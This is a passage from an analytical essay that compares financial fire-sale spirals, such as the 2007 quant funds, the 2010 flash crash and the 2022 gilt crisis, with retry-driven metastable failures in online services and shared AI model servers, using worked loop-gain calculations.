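Brunnermeier and Pedersen point out that the direct losses from Russia's default were tiny compared with the value of American stocks and bonds. That is weak evidence of amplification, because a default also gives investors reason to think that other borrowers may be riskier than they had thought. Kyle and Obizhaeva left LTCM out of their study because they had no reliable figures for the forced sales. The episode therefore illustrates the mechanism well but provides little evidence of its strength.

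### The quantitative funds of August 2007

Quantitative funds, or "quants", used computer programs to choose trades according to fixed rules. Many held hundreds of shares that their programs rated as cheap and bet equal amounts against hundreds rated as expensive, so that a rise or fall in the whole market would hardly affect them. *When Everyone Runs for the Exit* (Pedersen, 2009) cites estimates that they had roughly $300–400 billion of positions in each direction by mid-2007.

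The funds' portfolios overlapped. Pedersen argues that this could happen without copying, because skilled traders who analyse the same data with the same goal will tend to pick some of the same shares. Competition also pushed the funds closer to their limits. Khandani and Lo tested a simple strategy of the type these funds used, which each day buys the shares that did worst the day before and bets against those that did best. Its average daily profit, before trading costs, fell from 1.38 per cent in 1995 to 0.13 per cent in 2007. To keep their returns up, funds borrowed more, and positions worth four to ten times a fund's capital became common.

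The trouble began outside the stock market, with heavy losses on American mortgages in June and July. To raise cash, some banks and hedge funds sold what they could sell easily, including shares. A second study, *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2008), reconstructs the timing from records of individual trades. Khandani and Lo estimate that by 26 July, a trade of $5,000 moved a share's price as much as a trade of $353,000 had on 2 July. A burst of selling began at 10.45 am on 1 August and ended within the hour. A larger one began when the market opened on 6 August and lasted until about 1 pm.

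Over the next three days, the test strategy, which assumes no borrowing, lost 6.85 per cent. A fund that chose shares by their recent performance and held positions worth eight times its capital would have lost about 31 per cent on 8 and 9 August alone. It would have had to close almost a third of its positions to bring them back to eight times its capital, and its sales would have most hurt the funds with the most similar portfolios. Some brokers estimated that quants as a group cut their positions roughly in half.

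The traders who normally absorb such sales appear to have withdrawn as well. Khandani and Lo simulated a trader who, much like a market-maker, buys shares that have fallen in the past five minutes and sells those that have risen. This strategy made small losses on 6 and 7 August and losses about fifteen times as large on 8 August. Khandani and Lo suspect that the first losses alerted fast-trading hedge funds to a wave of selling bigger than they could handle. Unlike official market-makers, these funds had no duty to keep trading, so they could cut their exposure. Their withdrawal would have made trading harder for everyone else even if no lender had raised a margin.

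News is an unlikely explanation for the losses. The S&P 500 rose on both 7 and 8 August, while portfolios designed to be unaffected by market moves were collapsing. On 7 August, a typical quant portfolio that Pedersen followed minute by minute lost money in 90 per cent of all ten-minute intervals. Price moves caused by news should be much harder to predict. On Friday 10 August, prices reversed, and Khandani and Lo's test strategy regained 5.92 per cent in a day. Its return for the whole week was −0.43 per cent, which is ordinary. A fund that kept its positions all week would have lost almost nothing, but many funds had cut theirs to obey risk limits and so missed part of the recovery.

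Feedback between the funds is harder to prove. Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' own records and call their account "indirect, tentative, and speculative". One large fund may have had to sell after a margin call, or several managers may have independently decided to borrow less without knowing how many others held the same shares. In the second case, part of the fall was a common shock rather than feedback. The timing suggests some feedback, because the heaviest losses came two days after the main selling, when funds that had not started the selling were also cutting their positions. The researchers attribute the recovery to new money and the end of the original sale. No authority intervened in these shares to stop the fall.

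The same test strategy showed no stress in August 1998, when LTCM was failing. Khandani and Lo take the difference between 1998 and 2007 as a sign that hedge funds had become more closely connected. By then, losses on mortgages could spread to a portfolio of ordinary shares because the same institutions held both.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The flash crash took minutes, and its trigger is much better documented. At 2.32 pm New York time, on a day when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, a type of S&P 500 futures contract, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes these details from the official inquiry. It also uses a record of every trade by more than 15,000 accounts,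 which few studies of a crisis have.

Sixteen accounts were classified as high-frequency traders, which buy and sell constantly and try to hold almost nothing. In the three days before the crash, they made about a third of all trades by volume, so the market seemed to have plenty of willing buyers. But together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower market-makers held at most 1,500. While the price was falling, investors reducing their holdings sold about 34,000 more contracts than investors increasing theirs bought. The high-frequency traders and market-makers could hold only a small part of that difference for more than a few moments.

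Once the fast traders held as many contracts as they were willing to hold, they began "to quickly buy and then resell contracts to each other", according to the official inquiry, as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. This "hot potato" trading produced heavy volume but no lasting buyers. The mutual fund's program sold faster as volume rose, as though heavy trading meant the market could absorb more, but much of that volume was the same contracts changing hands.

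Between 2.41 and 2.44 pm, the futures price dropped by about 3 per cent. By 2.45 pm, buyers were bidding for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. Just before this, the price had fallen sharply as the fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier.

Yet Kirilenko and colleagues found that the second-by-second relationship between these traders' holdings and prices was not significantly different during the fall from on the three previous days. Even on quiet days, high-frequency traders tended to buy just before the price rose and sell just before it fell, and they quickly got rid of whatever they held. On 6 May, they did the same while a much larger seller was in the market. An earlier version of the study, *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the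 crash but that their responses made it worse. The two conclusions are compatible, because trading that does no harm on most days can add to a fall during an unusually large sale.

The exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds at 2.45 pm. Prices then steadied, and by 3.08 pm they were nearly back to their starting level. So quick a recovery makes it very unlikely that news about American companies caused the crash. The disruption was worse for individual shares. Many small investors had left stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a set level, and these orders reached a market with few buyers. In twenty minutes, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2.40 pm.

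Menkveld (2017) instead attributes the crash to a break between markets. Normally, arbitrageurs buy futures from a large seller and sell the equivalent shares elsewhere, which connects the seller to buyers in many places. When they stop, the seller can reach only the buyers in one market. An article in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, reports that prices on different exchanges had moved apart just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first also crashed first. On this account, the price could collapse without repeated rounds of forced selling, because the seller had lost most of its available buyers at once.

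Kyle and Obizhaeva's figures are consistent with both explanations. The price fell more than eight times as far as they predict for a sale of that size. If feedback caused the entire excess, the loop gain would be nearly 0.9. They attribute the gap mainly to the speed of the sale, because buyers with minutes to respond demand a lower price than buyers with days. None of these studies found that margin calls drove the crash, so it fits the general idea of a cascade better than the specific model of a margin spiral.

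### UK pension funds in September 2022

The British gilt crisis comes closest to the textbook spiral. Pension schemes buy gilts, which are UK government bonds, through liability-driven investment (LDI) funds. These funds borrow so that their value moves in line with the pensions the schemes have promised. When gilt prices fall, an LDI fund has to give its lenders more collateral, and it can raise the cash by selling gilts.

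On 23 September 2022, the government announced large tax cuts and extra spending. In four days, the interest rate on gilts rose by more than a percentage point, and their price fell steeply. Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker (2024), in *What caused the LDI crisis?*, estimate that LDI funds' sales accounted for half of the fall and that the government's plans probably accounted for the rest. If the sales were entirely a response to the half caused by the government's plans, they doubled the original shock, which corresponds to a loop gain of 0.5. That figure probably underestimates how strong the loop could have become, because the Bank of England intervened before it had ended on its own.

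Pinter (2023), in *An anatomy of the 2022 gilt market crisis*, used detailed records to show that firms with more borrowing against gilts and more exposure through interest-rate contracts sold more. Dislike of the budget alone would not explain that pattern. The LDI sector sold £36 billion of gilts in three weeks, and three firms made 70 per cent of those sales, according to Central Banking's *BoE paper explores 'anatomy' of gilts crisis*.

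The pension schemes behind the funds often had enough money to meet the collateral calls, but Pinter and colleagues found that they couldn't move it from separate accounts in time. The theory of spirals assumes that outside capital arrives slowly, and here even the funds' own investors were too slow. According to a letter by Cunliffe (2022), then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, fund managers had warned that several funds would probably have to start winding up the next morning. Their lenders would then have sold the gilts they held as collateral. Bank staff designed an intervention overnight on 27 September, and the Bank ended the spiral by temporarily buying gilts.

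### What recurs and what differs

The size of the first sale is a poor guide to how far prices will fall. Measured against normal trading, the forced sales of 1929 were almost 180 times as large as the sale that started the 2010 flash crash, but prices fell only about five times as far. The speed at which buyers with money can arrive, compared with how soon sellers need them, matters more. In 1929 buyers were already waiting, in 2022 they existed but needed days to arrive, and in 2010 a five-second pause gave them enough time to return.

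The sellers in these crises usually shared a rule or a portfolio, and most did not know how much others would have to sell at the same time. The limits that forced them to act varied widely. Falling prices directly tightened the limits of LTCM and the LDI funds by using up their capital or collateral, while the high-frequency traders of 2010 reached a fixed limit on how much they would hold. The remedy depends on the kind of limit. New capital can stop a spiral of margin calls, as it did for LTCM, but traders who refuse to hold anything for more than a few seconds need time to find other buyers.

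Famous crises also make large sales seem more likely to cause a crash than they are. Kyle and Obizhaeva calculate that sales as large as the one behind the flash crash should occur several times a year. Most cause no crash, probably because the sellers sell more slowly.

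## How retries keep a shared service overloaded

When a request to an online service fails, most software sends it again. One repeated request does little harm and often succeeds. But when a service is overloaded, thousands of clients may repeat their requests at once, and the repeats can keep it overloaded after the original cause is gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "metastable failure" for an overload that sustains itself like this. Brooker (2021), a cloud engineer, recommended the paper in a blog post but thought it overstated its novelty, because control engineers and operations researchers already knew such problems well.

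A client that resends a request is much like a trader who sells to meet a margin call, except that the sale raises some cash, while a repeated request can take up a server's time without helping anyone.

### Stable, vulnerable and failed states

Bronson and colleagues distinguish three states, and *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) defines them more exactly. In the stable state, the load is low enough that the system recovers from any temporary overload without help. In the vulnerable state, the system copes with its normal load, but a temporary overload can push it into the failed state. In the failed state, it is permanently overloaded and does almost no useful work, though its machines may be fully busy.

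A vulnerable system fails when a trigger sets off a sustaining effect. The trigger is an event that pushes the load above capacity, either by raising the load (such as a rush of visitors) or by reducing capacity (such as a faulty software update). The sustaining effect is a feedback loop that keeps the system overloaded after the trigger ends.

Retries are the most common reason an overload continues, but there are others, such as an empty cache. A cache stores recent answers, and if it can answer nine out of ten requests, a database that can handle 300 requests a second is enough for a service that receives 3,000. If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 requests reach the database and time out. No answers come back to refill the cache, so the overload continues.

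Huang and colleagues prove that a system always recovers if its normal load is below a threshold:

stable load = capacity / largest possible amplification

No load is safe if clients can retry without limit. If they retry at most twice, each request causes at most three attempts, so a service that normally runs below a third of its capacity is safe. Above that threshold, whether the service recovers depends on the size and length of the trigger. A service that normally runs at half its capacity will still recover if requests average fewer than two attempts each when the trigger ends. Few operators want to pay for three times as many machines as they normally need, so they knowingly run their services in the vulnerable state.

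Huang and colleagues searched more than 600 public incident reports (Huang, 2022) to find out how often such failures happen. They identified 21 metastable failures and added one from inside Twitter, for a total of 22 at 11 organisations. About 45 per cent of the triggers were engineers' errors, such as faulty configuration changes, and about 35 per cent of the incidents involved a spike in load. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. The outages most often lasted four to ten hours, and one lasted over three days. At least four of 15 major outages in a decade at Amazon Web Services (AWS), a large cloud provider, were metastable.

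These failures are therefore rare but account for a considerable share of the worst outages. The numbers are approximate because many reports gave few details, and the researchers sometimes had to guess whether there was a feedback loop. Companies also tend to publish reports on their more serious incidents, so the survey probably missed many short ones.

### Why a long queue prevents recovery

*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. A client that waits five seconds without a response sends the request again, up to five times. The load rises to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then returns to 5. The server recovers if its queue can hold only 35 requests, but if the queue can hold 150, the server does not recover in the remaining half-hour of the simulation.

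During the surge, the queue grows by five requests every second. After ten seconds, 50 requests are waiting, and a new one takes five seconds to reach the front, the longest its client will wait. From then on, clients give up waiting and send copies of their requests, which make the queue grow faster. Even without the copies, the queue would reach 150 requests 30 seconds into the surge.

A request that joins a full queue of 150 waits 15 seconds, and its client gives up ten seconds before the server reaches it. The server still handles ten requests a second, so an operator who watches only throughput will see nothing wrong, even though every answer comes too late. When the surge ends, the five new requests that arrive each second also time out. With five retries, each becomes six attempts, for a total of as many as 30 attempts a second. The server can handle only ten, so the queue stays full.

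With a limit of 35, the wait is at most about 3.5 seconds. The server turns away requests that find the queue full, but it answers the ones it accepts in time, and an answered request needs no retry. After the surge, it has spare capacity for five requests a second, which it uses to work through the remaining retries. The short queue also helps during the surge, when about ten clients a second get an answer in time, whereas with the long queue almost nobody does after the first ten seconds.

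The simple calculation gives a dividing line of 50 queued requests, while the researchers' own model gives about 40, with at least 30 more about to be retried. The model's line is probably lower because service times vary, so some requests time out even when the average wait is under five seconds.

The earlier example of loop gain assumed that an API keeps answering 1,000 requests a minute no matter how many others fail, so a drop in demand would clear the excess. Here the overload also cuts the server's useful output to nearly zero, so even a drop in demand to half of capacity does not end the overload. The server has two stable conditions at the same load, like the market with two stable prices in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's example. Someone has to empty the queue or stop the retries to return the server to normal.

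### Finding the danger before an outage

Testing a real service with every combination of queue length, timeout and load would take too long. Isaacs and colleagues therefore use a chain of four tools, each slower and more realistic than the one before. The first, a Markov model, describes the service by the number of requests in the queue and the number waiting to be retried, and calculates the probability of each possible change in these numbers. It can draw a map within milliseconds that shows which combinations of the two numbers the service will probably recover from. Its calculations take seconds to minutes, so engineers can check thousands of settings.

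They then run a few dozen of the suspicious settings through a simulator that follows individual requests, which takes minutes. Next, they use an emulator, which takes hours. It runs Amazon's real communication software, but its server sleeps for as long as the real work would take instead of doing it. Finally, engineers stress-test the real service with the settings that the other tools predict will cause a failure.

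The first tool replaces individual timers with averages, so it is least accurate when there are many retries, which is when accuracy matters most. Even the simulator and the emulator disagreed: after the surge, retries made up a 20 per cent higher share of requests in the emulator than in the simulator. The researchers had not yet found out why. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025), a follow-up by the same group, studies mathematically which queue sizes, loads and retry rules make such failures possible.

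In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to prove that a system will recover. They define a metastable fault as a cycle in the design in which each part can disturb the next while recovering. A metastable failure happens only if the disturbing actions keep coming before the helpful ones. They prove that every metastable failure requires such a fault, but a system with the fault need not fail.

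Their main example is a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and receives 30 new ones. A client program resends every unanswered request every four steps. If P requests are overdue, it sends P/4 copies per step, and the total exceeds the server's capacity when

30 + P/4 > 35

so the tipping point is 20 overdue requests. The server could recover if it dealt with new requests before copies, or if clients waited longer after each failure.

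Some metastable failures don't look like overloads. On a large gaming platform, a control program had to keep a minimum number of servers active. After some servers crashed, the others were overloaded and failed to send the regular signals that showed they were running. The program put these servers to sleep and woke others to replace them. But servers went to sleep immediately and took longer to wake, so for a while even fewer shared the work, and they failed to send their signals too. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones had recovered.

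Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed a control program that delays each sleep command until the replacement servers have had time to wake, and proved that it always restores the minimum number of active servers. Their proof applies to a simplified model in which servers stop being overloaded as soon as enough of them are active. They call their method a modest first step, and it does not yet cover the full code of a production system.

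### Retries nested inside an agent

An AI agent can retry at several levels that don't coordinate with each other. The agent may repeat a failed step. The tool it uses for that step may have its own retry rule, and may send its requests through a software kit that also retries. OpenAI's Python kit resends a failed request twice by default, as Zhang and Wang note in *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026). If each of the three levels makes three attempts, one step can cause 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls.

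Whether it does depends on how likely each call is to fail. If that chance is p and a client makes up to N attempts, the average number of calls is

1 + p + p² + … + pᴺ⁻¹ = (1 − pᴺ) / (1 − p)

*Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (Mehan and Saluja, 2026) uses this formula for a single client. Three nested levels that each retry the same call behave like one client with N = 27, which gives the following averages.

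| Chance that a call fails | Calls with three attempts at one level | Calls with three attempts at each of three levels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 3.0 | 27.0 |

Nested retries add little load when failures are occasional, so ordinary tests will rarely reveal a problem. They multiply the load only when nearly every call fails, as in a severe overload. An agent can also keep sending calls for 54 minutes if each one times out after two minutes and no deadline or budget stops it.

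Mehan and Saluja examined how programmers set up retries in 200 popular open-source Python projects. Their search found retry code in 23 projects, but a check for missed cases suggests that about 41 per cent contain some. Of 113 retry settings, 31 per cent resend immediately, and only one adds a random delay, which keeps clients from all retrying at once. None of the 23 projects coordinates its retries with other services.

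In a simulated chain of five services, Mehan and Saluja also found that retries can lower the success rate. When three of the services failed 60 per cent of their requests, 55.4 per cent of requests succeeded without retries and 41.5 per cent with them. The researchers' explanation is that retries took places in the queue from new requests. But the measured load rose by only 34 per cent, from half of capacity to about two-thirds, and it is unclear why queues would fill at that level. Their formula for a chain had allowed for up to ten times the load. The simulation is therefore weaker evidence than measurements on real model servers.

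### Long requests on an overloaded model server

Zhang and Wang took such measurements on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, which they ran on one graphics processor with vLLM, a program for serving language models. Each call had a prompt of about 12,000 tokens. Clients gave up after 120 seconds and made at most four attempts. The researchers raised the load from its normal 60 per cent of capacity to 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds, then watched for 12 minutes.

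The service recovered eight to nine minutes after the burst when clients did not retry, but it did not recover when they did. With retries, clients received no answer to any call they made in those 12 minutes. Attempting each call four times raises a load of 60 per cent of capacity to 2.4 times capacity, and the measured load was between 2.3 and 2.5 times capacity. The server was completing work at over 95 per cent of its capacity, but its answers came too late for the clients. Two larger models failed in the same way.

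The size of the burst mattered for the same reason that the length of the queue did in Isaacs and colleagues' example. A burst of 1.5 times capacity left 54 seconds of unfinished work, less than the 120-second timeout, and all three models recovered despite the retries. The burst of 2.7 times capacity left 182 seconds, and none recovered. After a burst of twice capacity, which left 107 seconds, two models recovered and one did not, though the researchers ran each of these tests only once.

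Zhang and Wang found that the service did not recover even when the server stopped work on calls whose clients had given up. Clients received answers to between 13 and 38 per cent of the calls they made after the burst. Most calls now left the queue because their clients gave up. A retry joined the back of the queue and reached the front about 120 seconds later, as its own time ran out. The server typically began to read the prompt less than half a second before the client left. In the runs that the researchers traced in detail, about four fifths of the prompt tokens the server processed belonged to calls it then abandoned.

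Retries waste more work when prompts are long, because the server has to read the whole prompt before it can produce the first word of an answer. A retry might reuse what the server had already read, but in these runs it could reuse only the first 2,000 tokens, which all prompts shared. The waste is also hard to see because vLLM counts a prompt only when the answer begins. Its counter missed between a fifth and two thirds of the prompt tokens that the server had accepted, so an operator who relied on it would have thought the server was much less busy than it was.

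Other retry rules can have milder effects. Zhang and Wang cite a test by Mukherjee (2026) in which retries after an eight-second timeout raised the load on a similar server by 35 per cent. Zhang and Wang's own test used a shorter timeout than many clients do. If clients waited ten minutes, the loop could start only once the server had about ten minutes of unfinished work.

The simulated clients sent new calls on schedule whether or not earlier ones had been answered, whereas an agent usually waits for an answer before it takes the next step. If the server drops abandoned calls, a hundred agents that each wait for an answer can't have more than a hundred calls in the queue. This server handled 2.78 calls a second, so it would clear that queue in 36 seconds, well before the 120-second timeout. The delay would exceed the timeout only if more than about 330 agents were waiting. A small fleet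 on its own server is therefore fairly safe from this kind of failure, but a public service with many thousands of agents isn't, nor is a fleet whose agents each send many calls in parallel.

### Shared allowances and restarted tasks

Retries can also keep agents locked out even when the processors have spare capacity, because all of a customer's agents may share one token allowance. An agent far into a long task sends its history with each call, so its retries use up that allowance especially fast.

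*FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in AI services, simulates the lockout from the ContinuityBench tests, using a provider that accepts 15 requests a minute. If each of the 100 conversations retries once a second, the provider receives up to 6,000 requests a minute. If they took turns instead, all 100 would get through in about seven minutes.

Agents can't always tell whether they have reached a limit. On 2 June 2026, a fault disabled a component that OpenAI uses to check rate limits. OpenAI (2026) reported that its systems then rejected requests from Codex, its coding agent, with code 429, as though the users had sent too many. An agent that cut its usage in response would have gained nothing.

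Tasks with many steps add another kind of repetition. If an agent loses its work when a step fails, it has to start again from the beginning. Suppose that a task has n steps and that each fails with probability q. The average number of steps the agent must run before it finishes is

((1 − q)⁻ⁿ − 1) / q

The same formula gives the average number of coin tosses needed for a run of n heads. A 20-step task takes an average of 22 steps at a failure rate of 1 per cent, 36 at 5 per cent, 72 at 10 per cent, and about 430 at 20 per cent. An agent that saves its progress and repeats only the failed step would need an average of 22 steps at 10 per cent and 25 at 20 per cent.

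Restarting a multi-step task can amplify load far more than retrying a single call, and often there is no fixed limit on the number of attempts. The extra load also makes each step more likely to fail, which leads to more restarts.

### Two outages and what sustained them

On 11 December 2024, all of OpenAI's services failed for more than four hours. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) traces the outage to a new monitoring program, which made thousands of machines send resource-intensive queries to the control system that manages them. The control system failed under the load. OpenAI's services also relied on it to look up one another's network addresses. For about 20 minutes, stored copies of the addresses hid the problem while engineers continued to install the program. When the copies expired, every service requested new addresses, which added to the load.

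Engineers identified the cause at 3.16 pm, the same minute customers began to notice the outage. But they could remove the program only through the control system it had overloaded, so they first had to reduce the load by other means. The last group of machines recovered at 7.38 pm.

Isaacs and colleagues list this outage as an example of metastable failure, but it fits the definition only partly because the monitoring program that triggered it kept running for most of the outage. The burst of address lookups made the overload worse, and the overload locked the engineers out, so they couldn't remove the program. When they regained access and removed it, most of the system began to recover immediately. A few groups of machines still had problems because many services were trying to download files at the same time.

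A much clearer case occurred during the AWS outage of October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how a software fault deleted the network address of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend, at 11.48 pm on 19 October. Engineers had restored the address by 2.25 am, but by then the fault had disrupted the program that manages the physical servers running the virtual machines AWS rents out. This program has to renew its connection with each server every few minutes, and it needs DynamoDB to do so. Many of these connections expired during the fault, and AWS could not start new virtual machines on those servers.

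When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to reconnect with a very large number of servers at once. Each attempt took so long that it timed out, and the program then added another to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for it. At 4.14 am, engineers began to limit incoming work and restart the program's machines, which emptied the queues, and by 5.28 am the program had reconnected with every server. The original fault lasted a little over two and a half hours, and this loop prevented recovery for another three. The retries came from AWS's own software, so customers could not have prevented the loop by retrying less often.

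A second loop appeared later that morning. Network settings were slow to reach new machines, so automatic health checks failed on some working equipment. The system removed that equipment from service and restored it when the next check succeeded. These constant changes overloaded the health checks, which delayed them and led the system to remove more capacity. As on the gaming platform, a safety mechanism made the shortage worse. Engineers ended this loop at 9.36 am by switching off the automatic removal.

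In smaller outages at OpenAI, retries slowed recovery without preventing it. On 3 February 2026, a faulty configuration change disrupted logins and ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI (2026) reported that most regions were working again within an hour, but in one region retries had increased the load on other systems, and full recovery took two hours longer.

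## A spiral model for AI agents

Brunnermeier and Pedersen's market model can be rewritten, term by term, for AI agents that share a service, because their market and an overloaded server each have two stable conditions. A small calculation then shows what keeps such a service in the worse of the two.

### From margins to tasks

In the translation, agents take the place of speculators, and the tasks they finish take the place of the shares that speculators can carry.

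| In the market | Among agents that share a service |
|---|---|
| Capital | The quota or budget an agent has left |
| Margin on a share | Capacity used per finished task, including failed attempts |
| Gap between price and fundamental value | Delay or failure rate |
| Financier that sets margins | Provider that sets and resets limits |
| Margin spiral | Overload raises the capacity that each finished task uses |
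| Loss spiral | Tasks time out, and agents lose the work and have to repeat it |
| Outside money that arrives slowly | Processors that take time to add |

The number of tasks that agents finish, multiplied by the capacity each one uses, cannot exceed their quota, just as total margin cannot exceed capital in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model. If a group of agents may use 500,000 tokens a minute and each task needs 50,000, the group can finish ten tasks a minute. If a third of attempts time out after using all their tokens, each finished task uses 75,000 tokens on average, and the group finishes fewer than seven a minute. The timeouts have the same effect as a 50% rise in a margin, even though the quota has not changed.

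Wasted work uses up the agent's own allowance, as a trading loss uses up capital. OpenAI, for example, counts unsuccessful requests towards its per-minute limits. Wasted work also takes processor time that other agents need, so their tasks use more resources too.

Like the financier, the provider controls how much each agent can do, but its motive is different. A financier wants to protect itself against default, whereas OpenAI says it limits individual customers so that as many people as possible can use the API without slowdowns. A provider may also misread a wave of retries. If its own fault caused them, they might still trigger the limit on sharp rises in use that Anthropic's *HTTP errors* describes, and the customers affected by the fault could then face tighter limits. An uninformed financier makes a similar mistake when it mistakes forced selling for bad news and raises the margin.

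### One hundred agents and 120 calls

The following numbers are invented for illustration and describe no real service. Each of 100 agents starts one task a minute. A task needs one successful call, and an agent retries a failed call up to three times. The service can handle 120 calls a minute. If a share f of all calls fails, 100f tasks need a second call, 100f² a third and 100f³ a fourth, so the total is

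calls = 100(1 + f + f² + f³)

Normally nothing fails, and the service has room for 20 more calls. Suppose a fault cuts capacity to 60 for one minute, so that 40 of the 100 calls fail. With f at 0.4, the formula gives 162 calls for the next minute. Capacity is back at 120 by then, but 26 per cent of the calls still fail, and this failure rate determines the number of calls in the minute after that.

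The table compares two versions of the service. One completes as many calls as it has capacity for, even when overloaded. The other wastes 30 per cent of its capacity whenever calls exceed that capacity, for example on answers that arrive after the agent has given up.

| Minute | Capacity | Calls, no waste | Share that fail | Calls, 30% waste | Share that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 100 | 40% | 100 | 58% |
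| 1 | 120 | 162 | 26% | 211 | 60% |
| 2 | 120 | 135 | 11% | 218 | 62% |
| 3 | 120 | 112 | 0% | 223 | 62% |
| 4 | 120 | 100 | 0% | 225 | 63% |
| Eventually | 120 | 100 | 0% | 228.5 | 63% |

Without waste, failures stop within three minutes of the fault. With waste, the service does not recover. Calls settle just above 228 a minute, and the service completes only 84 tasks a minute, although it has enough capacity for all 100 first attempts and 20 more. The formula slightly overestimates retries just after the fault, because no task can have reached its fourth attempt by then. Tracking each task individually makes the version without waste recover a minute earlier and does not change the final state of the version with waste.

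Simple algebra explains why the two versions end so differently. A task fails only if all four of its calls fail, so agents finish 100(1 − f⁴) tasks a minute, where f is the share of calls that fail. This can never exceed 100. Each finished task takes one successful call, but an overloaded service that wastes nothing completes 120 calls a minute. New tasks can't sustain that rate for long, so the backlog runs out however many retries the agents are allowed.

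If overload wastes 30 per cent of capacity, the service completes only 84 calls. The numbers balance when

100(1 − f⁴) = 84

which gives f⁴ = 0.16 and f = 0.63. Each finished task now uses 120/84, or 1.43 calls' worth of capacity, instead of one. Retries alone do not trap this system. Wasted work does, much as rising margins, and not borrowing as such, caused the sudden collapse in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's example.

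Waste also needs retries to continue. If the agents never retried, only 100 calls would arrive in the minute after the fault. The service could handle them all, and the waste would stop. Retries keep the number of calls above capacity, and waste keeps the number of finished tasks below the number that agents start. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe the usual classification of metastable failures, in which the sustaining effect either adds to the workload or reduces capacity, but the failure in this example needs both effects.

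A system with more spare capacity can tolerate more waste. Here, a sixth of capacity is normally free, so the service gets stuck only if overload wastes more than about a sixth. A service that normally runs at half its capacity would get stuck only if overload wasted more than half.

Once overload wastes more than that, even a small disturbance is enough to trap the service. The service handles 120 calls without a failure. If 121 arrive, the waste begins, 37 calls fail, and about 143 calls arrive in the next minute, 23 more than the service can handle. A one-minute cut in capacity to 99 calls would therefore trap the service, just as a cut to 60 would. In the stuck state, by contrast, ten additional calls lead to only about six more in the next minute, a loop gain of 0.56. Small disturbances die out there, so the stuck state is stable.

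Two assumptions make the example harsher than many real systems. First, waste jumps from nothing to 30 per cent, whereas in real systems it probably builds up gradually as delays lengthen. The sudden rise in retries is more realistic. *RetryGuard* (2025), a study of retries in cloud applications, shows mathematically that they increase very steeply as the load of original requests reaches capacity. Second, the agents start a new task every minute even if earlier ones are unfinished. If each agent worked on one task at a time and made at most one call a minute, the total could never exceed 100 calls a minute, and the overload would end when the fault did.

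### How much work overload wastes

Measurements on real model servers support the conclusion that retries and waste act together. Zhang and Wang found that without retries, their overloaded server recovered in eight to nine minutes, or in six if it also dropped abandoned calls. When there were no retries, the work wasted on abandoned calls delayed recovery but did not prevent it.

They also tested a much less wasteful form of retry, in which a proxy connected each retry to the work already under way for the same call. Clients still retried, but the server no longer had to start again each time, and service recovered. Of the study's 137 runs, which covered many settings, 80 recovered. In all 80, the proxy created jobs for the server more slowly than the server could complete them. One run stayed just below that limit, at 98 per cent of capacity, and still did not recover.

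Agents can make each other's tasks take more computation even when no call fails. A model server stores its calculations on each agent's earlier text in memory, in the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to process the whole history at every step. While an agent waits for a tool, such as a program that runs software tests, the server may delete that agent's cached calculations to make room for those of other agents. When the agent returns, the server has to repeat them.

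Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, traced this in a large deployment of agents based on DeepSeek-V3, an open model. At the start, nearly 90 per cent of the text the server needed was already in memory. As the agents' histories grew, that share collapsed and stayed low for more than 90 per cent of the run. Repeated calculations took up 49 per cent of the total time.

In the same study, a batch of 32 agents on 16 processors finished in 1,226 seconds, while a batch of 40 took 3,877 seconds. Adding eight agents cut the number finishing per minute by about 60 per cent. In a related test with the same batch sizes, the share of text found in memory fell from 78 to 35 per cent. *ThunderAgent* (2026) reports that the same problem made individual requests take up to seven times as long on another model.

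This is the closest known counterpart in computing to a margin spiral, because crowding raises the capacity that every agent needs per step. It is less clear whether the loop can sustain itself. Chen and colleagues gave the server a fixed batch of agents, and the pressure eased as some finished and freed their memory. Their experiment does not show what would happen if new agents kept arriving at a rate the server could normally handle.

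### Agents that trade with borrowed money

For trading agents, a similar calculation gives the loop gain. Suppose an agent keeps its assets at L times its equity, which is the part of its assets not financed by debt. If L is 5, an agent with $100 of assets has $20 of equity and $80 of debt. If the price falls by 1 per cent, its assets are worth $99 and its equity is $19. It may now hold only five times $19, or $95, so it must sell $4 of assets. In general, after a price fall of δ, the agent must sell a fraction (L − 1)δ of its holdings.

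The effect of these sales depends on how many buyers there are. Let I be the fraction by which the price would fall if the agents sold everything they hold, and assume that smaller sales have proportionately smaller effects. Let s be the share of the holdings whose owners follow the rule. A price fall of δ then causes a further fall of s·I·(L − 1)δ, so the loop gain is

g = s·I·(L − 1)

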